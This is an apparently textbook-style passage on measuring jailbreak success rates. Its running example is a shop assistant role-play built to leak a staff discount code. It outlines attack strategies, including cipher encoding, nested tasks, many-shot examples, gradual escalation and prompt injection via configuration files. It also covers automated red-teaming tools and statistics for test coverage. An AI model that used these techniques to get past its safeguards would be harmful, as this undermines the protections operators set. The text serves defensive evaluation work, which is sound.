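Maple and colleagues took their 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used a trained classifier as the judge. The refinement attack described earlier, with its nine configurations, is PAIR. The cipher attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the target a cipher that replaces letters, then sends the request in that cipher. Its 36 configurations vary the number of examples and the number of letters left unchanged, with six settings for each. The targets were small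 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Attack and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.94% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.08% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.69% | 0.842 | 43% |

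In percentage points, the gap between the best configuration and the average one is widest for bijection learning on Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded five times as often as the average one, but it failed on 19 requests where other configurations succeeded. An attacker who can switch configurations can therefore succeed on more requests than one who uses only the best, which is how Maple and colleagues answer the objection that only the best configuration matters because attackers will use it.

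However, the 81 percent comes from a configuration that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request isn't in cipher. The six configurations without a cipher have a mean ASR of 65.7 percent, a VSM of 0.19 and a union of 95 percent. Among the 30 that use a cipher, the mean ASR is 6 percent and the highest is 28 percent. Most of the success in this grid therefore came from prompts without a cipher, and a baseline of plain requests would show how much of that success the attack added.

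VSM depends heavily on which configurations the grid includes. If the PAIR grid for Mistral-7B had contained only the three configurations with three rounds of refinement, its VSM would have been 0.145 instead of 0.425. Adding 36 useless configurations to the bijection grid would raise its VSM from 0.80 to 0.90. VSM also doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is. Bijection learning has similar VSMs on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although its best configuration succeeded on 81 percent of requests on one model and 17 percent on the other.

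Union Coverage can only rise or stay level as the grid grows, so unions from grids of different sizes are not comparable. A larger grid also means more tries. Each configuration got one reply per request, so every request faced 36 tries in the bijection test. Suppose that all 36 configurations were identical and that each try had the average chance of success on Mistral-7B. The expected union would still be

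1 − (1 − 0.1594)^36 = 0.998.

A union of 100 percent is therefore weak evidence that different configurations break different requests. Running the best configuration 36 times on every request would be a useful comparison.

Union Coverage is useless for the shop because, with only one base request, it reaches 100 percent as soon as any combination works once. The VSM for the shop's table is 0.62 over all eight combinations and 0.25 over the four with the story. Maple and colleagues also recommend publishing the ASR of every configuration. This is more useful than either measure because readers can apply their own weights. The recalculations above were possible only because the full grids are public.

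### A distribution written as a program

Once a test has many factors and unequal weights, a description in prose can leave gaps that two testers would fill differently. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, designed a programming language for stating a prompt distribution exactly. A tester stores the pieces of possible prompts in a graph, a network of linked items, and gives them weights with a function called "meas". A command called "sample" divides each weight by the total and draws a piece at random. In simplified notation, the shop's program might contain these lines:

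```
role     = sample(cashier: 2, warehouse: 1, phones: 1)
approval = sample(yes: 1, no: 3)
layout   = sample(sheet: 1, ordinary: 1)
```

The chance of drawing a cashier story with the manager's approval and an ordinary reply is 2/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 in 16. Later draws can depend on earlier ones, so the tester could make the approval more common in cashier stories than in warehouse stories. Equal weights are one possible setting, and Lumos also uses them if the tester sets every weight to zero.

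Lumos runs the program as many times as the tester asks, sends each prompt to the target, and uses a standard method to calculate confidence bounds from the judge's verdicts. Every run starts from the same state with new random numbers, which makes the draws independent. This works only if outside tools, such as the judge, keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test.

The same research group had already defined distributions of random jailbreak prefixes, meaning text placed before a request. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, tested whether models gave biased answers to prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. They used three distributions:

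- random strings of a fixed length;
- mixtures that keep every instruction of one well-known jailbreak, insert instructions from others with a set probability, and occasionally replace a fragment of text at random;
- one jailbreak with random noise added to its numerical representation inside the model.

They state that the true distribution of human-written jailbreaks is unknown. They chose evenly spread noise because they knew of no distribution that would make the jailbreaks stronger.

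The choice of distribution greatly changed the results. On 250 prompts about professions, the average bounds on the chance of an unbiased result from the small model Mistral-7B were 92 to 100 percent with random strings, but 22 to 42 percent with mixtures. On 48 prompts about racial stereotypes, the bounds for mixtures were 85 to 99 percent, while 73 percent of results were unbiased with the original jailbreak, so mixing in other instructions had apparently weakened it there. Each figure depends on the prefix program as much as on the model, so reporting only one as the model's resistance to jailbreaks would be misleading.

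Lumos can express the mixtures in a few lines, so another tester can change a weight and run the test again. Combining fixed pieces tends to produce stiff, repetitive prompts. A Lumos program can call an outside tool, such as a language model, to rewrite them more naturally, but it cannot guarantee that a rewritten prompt still makes the same request.

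## Generating variants with a language model

A tester who needs hundreds of variants of the cashier prompt will usually have a language model, the generator, write them. The generator works in minutes and writes more natural prompts than a program that joins fixed pieces of text. But the leak rate then measures how often the assistant leaks in response to the kinds of prompts the generator tends to write, so the generator and its instructions help define the test distribution.

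Testers use generators in three ways. Paraphrasing rewords the prompt but keeps its request and strategy. Transfer applies the same strategy to a new base request. Scenario generation keeps only the unwanted behavior and invents situations where it might appear.

| Operation | Stays fixed | Changes | Population the rate can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Request and strategy | Wording | Rewordings of the seed prompt |
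| Transfer | Strategy | Base request | The strategy applied to a stated set of requests |
| Scenario generation | Unwanted behavior | Situation, and often strategy | Situations that this generator invents under stated instructions |

The wider operations leave more choices to the generator, which makes the population harder to describe. Even scenario generation may miss strategies nobody has seen yet.

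### Rewording the seed prompt

Paraphrasing instructions set how far a variant may move from the original. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a study of defenses for language model applications, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write five variants of each attack, with instructions to keep the intent, vary the synonyms, sentence order and framing, and avoid the original's trigger words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) paraphrased personality descriptions rather than jailbreaks and kept them much closer to the originals, requiring the same number of sentences and a length within 10 percent.

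Both methods produce paraphrases, but the two sets would represent different populations. Banning trigger words might remove "cashier" and "training" from the shop's prompt, and the role-play may depend on those words. The leak rate for such variants is weak evidence of the rate for customers who copy the prompt and change a few phrases.

Some attacks work about as well after they are reworded. *GitInject* (2026) tested two prompt injections against an AI coding agent, placing each in a configuration file and in the description of a proposed code change. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each attack for each location, and each ran once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in the configuration file worked and all 20 in the description failed, as the originals had. The outcome depended on location, with no visible effect from wording. But with only ten paraphrases per attack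 in each location, an attack with a true success rate of 74 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of working all ten times.

Other attacks depend on their exact characters. Some automated searches produce strings that look like nonsense but change the model's reply. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses paraphrasing as a defense against these, because a paraphrase keeps the natural language instructions but loses the nonsense that made the attack work. A tester who paraphrases such a seed prompt will mostly test the plain request.

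How well a jailbreak survives paraphrase depends on the target model as well as the seed prompt. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an injection attack on AI agents that make payments survives paraphrase "though not on every model". The paper attributes the exception to how that model was trained to treat injected claims. Testers therefore can't tell from one target how brittle a jailbreak will be on another.

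A brittle seed prompt can work reliably as written but very rarely when reworded. Suppose the cashier prompt leaked the code in 60 percent of reruns, but only 20 of 1,000 rewordings (2 percent) did. Both rates would be correct. The 60 percent rate better predicts what customers will get if they copy the exact prompt from a forum, while the 2 percent rate is closer if they write their own versions. Some drop is also likely because the tester chose the seed prompt for its success and did not choose the rewordings that way.

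### Applying the strategy to new requests

Transfer shows whether a jailbreak unlocks one forbidden answer or many. A draft scale from Anthropic for rating the severity of cyberattack jailbreaks includes a score for breadth, which is how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0. The shop has one base request, so it would need transfer only if its system prompt held other secrets, such as wholesale prices.

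In *Rapid Response*, the main early study of transfer, Peng, Michael and colleagues (November 2024) asked whether a company that had seen one example of a new jailbreak could quickly block the rest of its family. In their method, called jailbreak proliferation, they gave Llama 3.1 70B one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model first summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied the same strategy and structure to the new request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over the harmful requests.

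They used six strategies:

- refining a prompt repeatedly with an attacking model;
- nesting the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a program;
- asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing;
- filling the prompt with examples of harmful answers;
- escalating gradually over several messages;
- encoding the request in a cipher.

Each strategy had a familiar test set, with attacks in the same form as the observed examples, and an altered set, with changes such as a different code for the cipher or more examples of harmful answers. Each set came from running the attacks on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and no request appeared in more than one set.

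The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind a filter that checked incoming prompts. Peng and colleagues compared five defenses that learned from the variants. The best one further trained the filter on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. After one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 99.6 percent on familiar attacks and 93.6 percent on altered ones, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless messages. Another defense, which blocked prompts matching text patterns, also did well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on altered ones.

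Training on the variants greatly improved the best defense. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, the average attack success rate (ASR) over both test sets was 12 percent. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, it fell to about 1.3 percent. The choice of generator mattered less. The generators ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the ASR by about 40 percent, though not steadily.

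These results show that the variants resemble their families closely enough to teach a filter what to block. Because a filter can learn to recognize two kinds of prompt whatever their proportions, the results do not show that each kind of variant is as common in the generated set as in real attacks.

Suppose the generator writes 90 percent cashier stories and 10 percent warehouse stories, while real attackers do the reverse. A filter trained on the generated set might still block both kinds perfectly. But if the unfiltered assistant leaks the code in response to 60 percent of cashier stories and 5 percent of warehouse stories, its leak rate is 54.5 percent on the generated set and 10.5 percent on real attacks. A variant can also help train the filter without working as a jailbreak.

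In a 2025 report on the safeguards for its models, Anthropic tested proliferation on attacks written by people. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters trained on model-written examples, and split them by date. Training on variants of the earlier prompts cut the ASR on the later ones from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 benchmark because attackers had time to change their methods between the two halves. But they could not respond to the new filter, because they wrote their prompts before it existed. False alarms on one set of biology questions also rose, from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

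Companies now report how often they block a single discovered jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter after Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases" but does not describe the cases. They could be reruns of the prompts in Amazon's report, rewordings of those prompts, or uses of the same technique on new software, and 99 percent would mean something different for each.

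Publishing the test prompts would settle such questions, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that most work on new jailbreaks contributes an attack method and little of it releases a test set. The paper describes a filter in commercial use that its developers updated over six rounds as new threats appeared, and releases test sets for three jailbreak techniques and three neglected kinds of harm.

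### Inventing new situations

Scenario generation starts from a description of the behavior, so it doesn't need a jailbreak at all. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool for this purpose, which Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher writes a configuration file with a description of the behavior, any example conversations and the choice of models. Bloom then works in four stages:

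1. A model studies the description and examples and writes an account of what the test should measure.
2. A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. A model plays the user, and any software tools the target calls, until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behavior.

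Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The simulated user adapts to the target's replies to try to bring out the behavior, so this share applies to conversations with a motivated user rather than ordinary ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions given a deliberate quirk, such as flattery or excessive deference to users. They created ten quirks with system prompts and generated 50 conversations for each version, repeating the process three times. Bloom separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The same description of each quirk guided both the altered model and Bloom, which probably made the differences easier to find than they would be for a flaw without such an exact description.

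They also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Neither check validates the rate itself. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate of a behavior in a target model is generally unknown, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. They advise researchers to cite every Bloom result with its configuration file.

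Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute rates, but they can also depend on the settings. When Anthropic announced Bloom, it wrote that "model rankings remain largely consistent" across configurations. The detailed results for four Claude models, tested for bias toward their own work, are more mixed. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied conversation length, and 0.38 when they varied the amount of reasoning by the model running the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three varied.

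For the shop, Bloom might generate scenarios with an angry customer whose coupon was rejected, or someone claiming to be a manager locked out of the till. Such scenarios could reveal leaks that no variant of the cashier prompt would trigger. But Bloom normally writes a new system prompt for each scenario, so the shop would have to configure Bloom to use the assistant's real system prompt.

### Keeping the prompts that work

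Generators produce many prompts that fail to jailbreak the target system. Discarding these prompts raises the measured success rate even if the system hasn't changed.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 rewordings of the cashier prompt. 400 have an 80 percent chance of getting the code and 600 have a 5 percent chance, so the average is 35 percent. The tester sends each one once and keeps those that work, which should be about 320 of the strong rewordings and 30 of the weak ones. If the tester sends these 350 again, they will get the code about 74 percent of the time. That rate is accurate, but only for the rewordings the tester kept.

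Using different models to select the prompts doesn't solve the problem. Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability on the target system and q its chance of surviving the selection. The average rate among the surviving prompts is

E[pq] / E[q] = E[p] + Cov(p, q) / E[q],

where E is the average over all the generated prompts. The covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive if prompts that pass the selection also tend to work on the target. The measured rate is then higher than the plain average E[p]. If the target itself does the selecting with one try per prompt, q equals p and the result is E[p²] / E[p], the earlier formula for retesting prompts that a search has found.

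Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used this effect deliberately to build demanding benchmarks in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran existing attack methods against four small "development models" to produce a large pool of prompts. They selected sets of 500 prompts from this pool using several methods, then tested each set on ten other models. The table shows the results for single-message attacks.

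| Test prompts | Average ASR on the ten models | Share of the 200 requests included |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench itself | 18.4% | 100% |
| Random selection from the pool | 53.1% | 95% |
| Most successful prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 77.5% |

Random selection and selection by success used the same pool of prompts and the same ten test models, so the difference of nearly 29 points comes from the selection. Selection by success chose the prompts that broke the most of the four development models. Testing on other models removes the luck that made some prompts look good during selection, but 81.8 percent is still the result for prompts chosen for their strength. Even the random selection is not neutral, because the attack methods had already adapted their prompts to the development models.

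Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare models using a benchmark that others could rebuild when it became too easy. Their validation supports this use. They rebuilt the benchmark in five ways, changing its size, leaving out a family of development models or excluding every prompt in the first version. The resulting rankings of the ten models correlated with the original ranking at 0.89 on average. Leaving out the development models from a tested model's own family changed that model's ASR by at most 1.6 points.

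Choosing the strongest prompts also made models harder to compare. With random selection, 86.7 percent of pairs of models had clearly different rates, but with the most successful prompts only 71.1 percent did. If nearly every prompt breaks nearly every model, it is hard to tell which model is safer.

### How the generator shapes the sample

Different models write different kinds of questions from the same instructions. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Adding two example questions, one from each side, made the questions more partisan in both directions.

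The mix of topics hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a tester who checked only the topics would have missed the shift. Similarly, the shop's tester could confirm that every variant is about staff training but not notice that the generator always makes the trainee polite.

Models also tend to repeat ideas. Bloom addresses this with a setting that controls what share of scenarios are new rather than altered copies. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios contains ten distinct ideas in five versions each. The meta-judge, a model that reviews the whole set, gave higher diversity scores as the setting rose. This shows that the setting works, but it doesn't show that the ten ideas are typical of what real users would try.

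The tester can express repetition as an effective number of ideas:

N = 1 / Σ s²,

where s is the share of variants that use each idea. If 50 rewordings use 50 different openings equally often, N is 50. If 40 of them open with a nervous trainee on the first day and the other 10 all differ, N is only about 1.6. Someone still has to decide what counts as the same idea, and should do so before seeing which variants leak the code.

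Raising the generator's temperature makes its word choices more varied, but often within the same basic story. It also increases the risk that a variant omits the request. Asking for all the variants in one reply helps the generator avoid repetition, but makes each variant depend on the ones before it. Separate conversations give independent variants, but more duplicates. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* used a single call at temperature 0.7 for each group of five variants, so the variants within a group are not independent draws.

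The generator may also recognize an attack and refuse to write some variants of it, as the paper on defending Gemini points out. Peng and colleagues avoided this by writing the start of the generator's answer themselves. If a tester skips the refused variants, the sample may lack the most blatant prompts, which could raise or lower the measured rate.

Counting the refusals at least limits the uncertainty. Suppose the generator refuses 100 of 1,000 calls, and 35 percent of the 900 variants it writes get the code. The rate for all 1,000 would be 31.5 percent if none of the missing variants worked and 41.5 percent if all of them did. If the generator refuses half the calls, the range is too wide to be useful, and the tester should choose another generator. The cashier prompt asks for a discount code, so refusals should be rare.

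### Screening the variants

The first check is whether the generator returned a variant at all. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a recommended paraphrasing instruction and an adversarial text, kept returning a sentence about the date of its training data. A more explicit instruction fixed this. Without this check, a tester could have sent that sentence to the target model hundreds of times and counted every harmless reply as a successful defense.

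A variant can be fluent but no longer make the original request. Peng and colleagues give examples from their own generator, including a request for a bomb that became a request for a household device to warn people in an emergency. Another variant, which they present as faithful, is labeled as identity theft but asks about suicide. Such mistakes matter more for measuring a rate than for training a filter. If a fifth of the shop's variants no longer asked for the code and therefore never got it, a true leak rate of 35 percent would be measured as 28 percent.

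Automatic similarity scores help to find variants that have drifted. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports such a score for each paraphrase alongside its ASR, so readers can see how close the wording stayed. But these scores can miss a changed request, since a long role-play in which only the last sentence has changed could still score high. For the shop, a person or a second model should check whether each variant asks for the staff code.

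The variant also has to keep the strategy. The earlier test of eight combinations showed that the training story rarely elicits the code unless the prompt also includes the manager's approval or the training sheet. A rewording that drops both would belong to the wider attack family, but it would no longer be a paraphrase of the cashier prompt. The tester should therefore require every variant to include the story, the approval and the sheet.

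Removing duplicates changes how much each version counts in the test. If the generator writes one version 30 times, keeping all 30 copies weights that version by how often the generator produced it, while keeping one copy weights all distinct versions equally. The shop wants a rate for distinct rewordings, so its tester removes duplicates, including those that differ only in punctuation or a name.

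The reviewer should do all this before anyone sends the variants to the assistant. Someone who already knows that a variant failed may be quicker to call it unfaithful, which would reintroduce selection by success. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* similarly fixed its set of paraphrases before measuring how well the defenses handled them.

Researchers can automatically remove unusable prompts by testing whether a model can understand them, which avoids selecting for prompts that get past the safeguards. For its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions, producing about 10,000 test prompts. It dropped methods that made prompts too complex for a "helpful-only" model, one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, to answer. The safeguards blocked 99.7 percent of the remaining prompts or the replies to them.

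A second test set in the same report did select for success. It came from an earlier bug bounty, a program that pays people to report flaws, and contained only attacks that had drawn answers at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's. The previous safeguards scored 93.1 percent on this set and the new ones 98.3 percent. These scores are useful for comparing the safeguards, but neither describes performance on all the attacks that people tried in the bounty.

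The shop can imitate the first screen with a copy of its assistant that has the code in its system prompt but no instruction to keep it secret. If this copy doesn't give the code in several tries, the variant probably no longer asks for the code, and a person should read the variant.

### A thousand rewordings of the cashier prompt

The shop's tester starts 50 separate conversations with the generator. Each contains only the cashier prompt and an instruction to reword it while keeping the training story, the manager's approval, the training sheet and the request for the code. The tester discards any rewording that fails the checks and starts another conversation with the same instruction, until 50 have passed.

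The generator then writes 20 variants of each rewording with smaller changes, such as a different sentence order or a more formal tone. The reviewer compares each variant with the original cashier prompt as well as the rewording it came from, because small changes in meaning can add up over two steps. The tester replaces any variant that fails this check with a new variant of the same rewording, so that each rewording keeps 20 variants and an equal share of the test.

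This gives 1,000 prompts from 50 separate rewordings of the story. A thousand small edits of a single rewording would mostly show how the assistant responds to that one version. Even so, variants of the same rewording will tend to succeed or fail together, so the 1,000 results contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

The tester sends each prompt to the unchanged assistant once, in a new conversation, and finds the code in 350 replies. The leak rate is 35 percent for rewordings that this generator writes under these instructions and that pass the checks. To repeat the test, another tester would need the generator's exact version, its temperature, both sets of instructions and the rules for rejecting variants. The tester also saves the rejected variants and the refusals, with the reason for each, so others can see what the screening removed.

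## Arguing that the variants cover enough

The 1,000 rewordings give the shop a leak rate for rewordings of the cashier prompt. The shop also wants a rate for the wider attack family of staff-training role-plays, so the tester asks the generator for new ones with other trainees and other reasons for needing the code. Coverage is how much of the family these prompts can reach. A tester who reports "good coverage" could mean any of three things.

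| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The test includes every listed factor level, or every pair of levels | The list, and a count of what the prompts include |
| The prompts differ widely in meaning | A stated measure of difference, and another set of prompts to compare the score with |
| The generator would rarely write a kind of prompt that the tester has not yet seen | Independent random draws, a rule for sorting prompts into kinds, and the number of kinds that came up exactly once |

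None of these claims is about how often the prompts work, unlike Union Coverage, which counts the base requests that an attack breaks.

### Testing every pair of levels

Suppose the tester lists three job roles and two levels each for the manager's approval, the layout and the language. That makes 24 combinations, but six prompts are enough to include every pair of levels.

| Role | Approval | Layout | Language |
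|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | yes | sheet | English |
| Cashier | no | ordinary | Spanish |
| Warehouse | yes | sheet | Spanish |
| Warehouse | no | ordinary | English |
| Phones | yes | ordinary | English |
| Phones | no | sheet | Spanish |

Any two levels from different columns, such as Spanish and the training sheet, appear together in at least one row. Software testers call such a set a covering array. The reduction in prompts grows with the size of the grid. For the 1,440 combinations described earlier, 40 prompts can include every pair.

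Covering arrays suit ordinary software because few of its failures depend on many conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. It also states that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. Test sets that cover most pairs can still miss many of these larger combinations. In NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a conventional test suite for spacecraft control software covered 94 percent of pairs but only 67 percent of four-way combinations.

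The shop's six prompts include all 30 pairs but only 24 of the 44 three-way combinations. If the assistant leaked the code only to a phone trainee with both the manager's approval and a training sheet, all six prompts would miss it. Attacks on language models often combine several techniques. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated prompt injection, cites earlier work in which the median collected attack template used three. Some templates may not need all three, but the finding is a reason to test more than pairs.

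The direct evidence for language models is not encouraging. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with malicious questions built from eight features, such as politeness, slang and type of harm. A method that covered four-way combinations of these features found about as many failures as random sampling, and the failures were about as varied. The four-way method reached 88 to 96 percent of the clusters formed from all the failures, depending on the model, and random sampling reached 89 to 96 percent.

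This is probably because their runs were long, at about 1,000 tests each. Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, and 1,000 random draws would almost certainly include any one of them. Likewise, a tester who draws hundreds of the shop's prompts at random will include all 24 combinations. A covering array is more useful when each test takes a lot of work, such as when a person has to conduct a long conversation.

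A covering array also can't replace the test distribution. 18 of the shop's 24 combinations have no chance of being selected, so the leak rate over the array's six prompts does not estimate the rate for the family. Trying a level once doesn't show that it is safe either, since a different prompt at the same level might work. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique.

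### Measuring how widely the prompts spread

A list of levels cannot show whether the prompts within each level are nearly identical. Testers often check this with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For n prompts with embeddings x, the average over all pairs is

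d = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over pairs with i < j.

This number means little without a comparison. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares an attacker model at each stage of training with the same model before training, to test whether its attacks on each forbidden behavior are becoming more alike. The shop could compare its generated role-plays with role-plays written by several people.

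The average distance can also hide repetition. Suppose half the role-plays are near copies of one cashier story, the other half are near copies of one warehouse story, and the two stories are 0.6 apart. The average distance is about 0.3, the same as in a set where every role-play is 0.3 from every other. The distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbor distinguishes the two sets, because it is close to 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbor measure and finds that generators playing expert red teamers tended to write prompts that were closer together, while those playing ordinary users wrote the most varied sets.

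Damianakis and Psounis warn that surface edits can inflate embedding distances without changing the attack. One alternative is to measure differences inside the target model. *RACC* (2026) uses a set of harmful prompts to find the internal activity related to safety, then checks how much of it a test set triggers. The shop cannot do this because it has no access to its commercial model's internals.

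Another alternative is to sort prompts into a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), an influential early example, crossed the type of harm with the style of attack and searched for a strong prompt for each cell. Its categories were fixed in advance, and the size of the grid limited the number of prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removed the limit on the number of prompts by keeping many per cell. *AutoPI* uses a much finer list of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection, grouped into six broad classes, and its generator attempts all 132.

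Many of these measures count only successful attacks, so they depend on the target as well as the generator. *ASPIRE* (2026), for instance, calculates the chance that two randomly chosen confirmed vulnerabilities fall into different categories. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) acknowledges that higher coverage of this kind can result from either a better red-teaming method or a less safe target. To judge the generator alone, the shop's tester should measure the spread of all the role-plays, including those that failed.

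*Jailbreak-Zero* also treats higher diversity as a sign of a "more representative" result, which does not follow. Fifty role-plays set on pirate ships, space stations and medieval farms would score well for diversity, but few customers would write one. Real attempts can be concentrated in one kind of jailbreak. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the conversations from a human red-teaming challenge into seven jailbreak families and found that one of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51 percent of the conversations. A set spread evenly over the seven families would give it 14 percent. The even set would be more diverse but less like what the participants did, and its success rate could differ because the families' success rates ranged from 9.4 to 17.2 percent.

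Test sets can also be too narrow. The usual benchmarks for AI agents include only two to four of the six classes in *AutoPI*'s list, according to the research behind it. Some classes, including social engineering, were far more common in attacks on a live defense than in the collected examples. A wide spread therefore helps find weaknesses that a narrow set would miss, but it doesn't show that the proportions are right.

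### The chance that the next prompt is something new

The shop needs random draws to estimate how much the tester has yet to see. Suppose the tester has the generator write 400 staff-training role-plays, each in a separate conversation, and sorts them into kinds by the trainee's job and the reason for needing the code. Some kinds come up dozens of times, and 12 come up exactly once.

Now take any one of the 400 and imagine that it was the last to arrive. It would have been new at that point only if no other role-play in the set was of the same kind, which is true of exactly 12 of them. The estimated chance that the next role-play belongs to a new kind is therefore

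U ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3 percent,

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. This is the Good–Turing estimate. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

The algebra is short. Let p be the probability that the generator writes a given kind. The chance that n draws all miss this kind and the next draw produces it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected unseen probability after n draws. The chance that the same kind comes up exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because the single appearance can fall in any of n + 1 places. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives

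E[f₁ after n + 1 draws] / (n + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ = E[U after n draws].

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states this identity and points out that the usual formula, f₁/n, when computed after 400 draws, estimates the unseen probability after 399. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the resulting overestimate is at most 1/n on average, or a quarter of a percentage point here.

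Chance is a larger source of error. For 400 draws, a general guarantee in the same paper puts the true value within about 26 percentage points of the estimate, with 95 percent confidence. That guarantee is very loose because it has to hold for every possible generator, but it shows that the 3 percent figure is not precise.

Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to software testing. The "species" can be paths through a program's code, and the samples come from a fuzzer, a tool that feeds the program huge numbers of random inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library in 12 hours, and 447 paths came up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

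A low chance of finding something new does not mean that few kinds remain. After those 12 hours, Böhme estimated that the fuzzer had found only 78 percent of the paths it could reach. The estimate also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≈ [(n − 1) / n] × f₁² / (2f₂).

If 9 of the shop's kinds came up twice, about 8 kinds would remain unseen, with a combined probability of roughly 3 percent. Statisticians usually treat the estimate of 8 as a lower bound, since the sample could miss many extremely rare kinds.

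### What counts as a kind

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) count kinds of failure instead of kinds of prompt. They used 4,961 real sessions with AI coding agents in which a language model had identified failures. They clustered the failures into 538 kinds and sampled repeatedly from the sessions. At first, the chance that a session would show a new kind of failure was about 15 percent. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10 percent.

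Their method also lets a developer check the result after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. This does not work with an ordinary margin of error, because someone who keeps checking may eventually see a low result by luck. The shop's tester should therefore either fix the number of draws in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

The result depends heavily on the sorting rule. The estimate is 100 percent if every distinct wording counts as its own kind, because all 400 role-plays are then unique, and 0 percent if every staff-training story counts as the same kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that in samples from language models, too, leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates the number of kinds seen once. Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. Under that rule, the shop could call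 a role-play new if a filter built to block the earlier ones would let it through.

The draws must also be independent. The earlier set of 1,000 rewordings would not work because it contains 20 variants of each rewording, so hardly any story appears only once. The estimate would therefore be close to 0 even if the generator could still produce many new stories.

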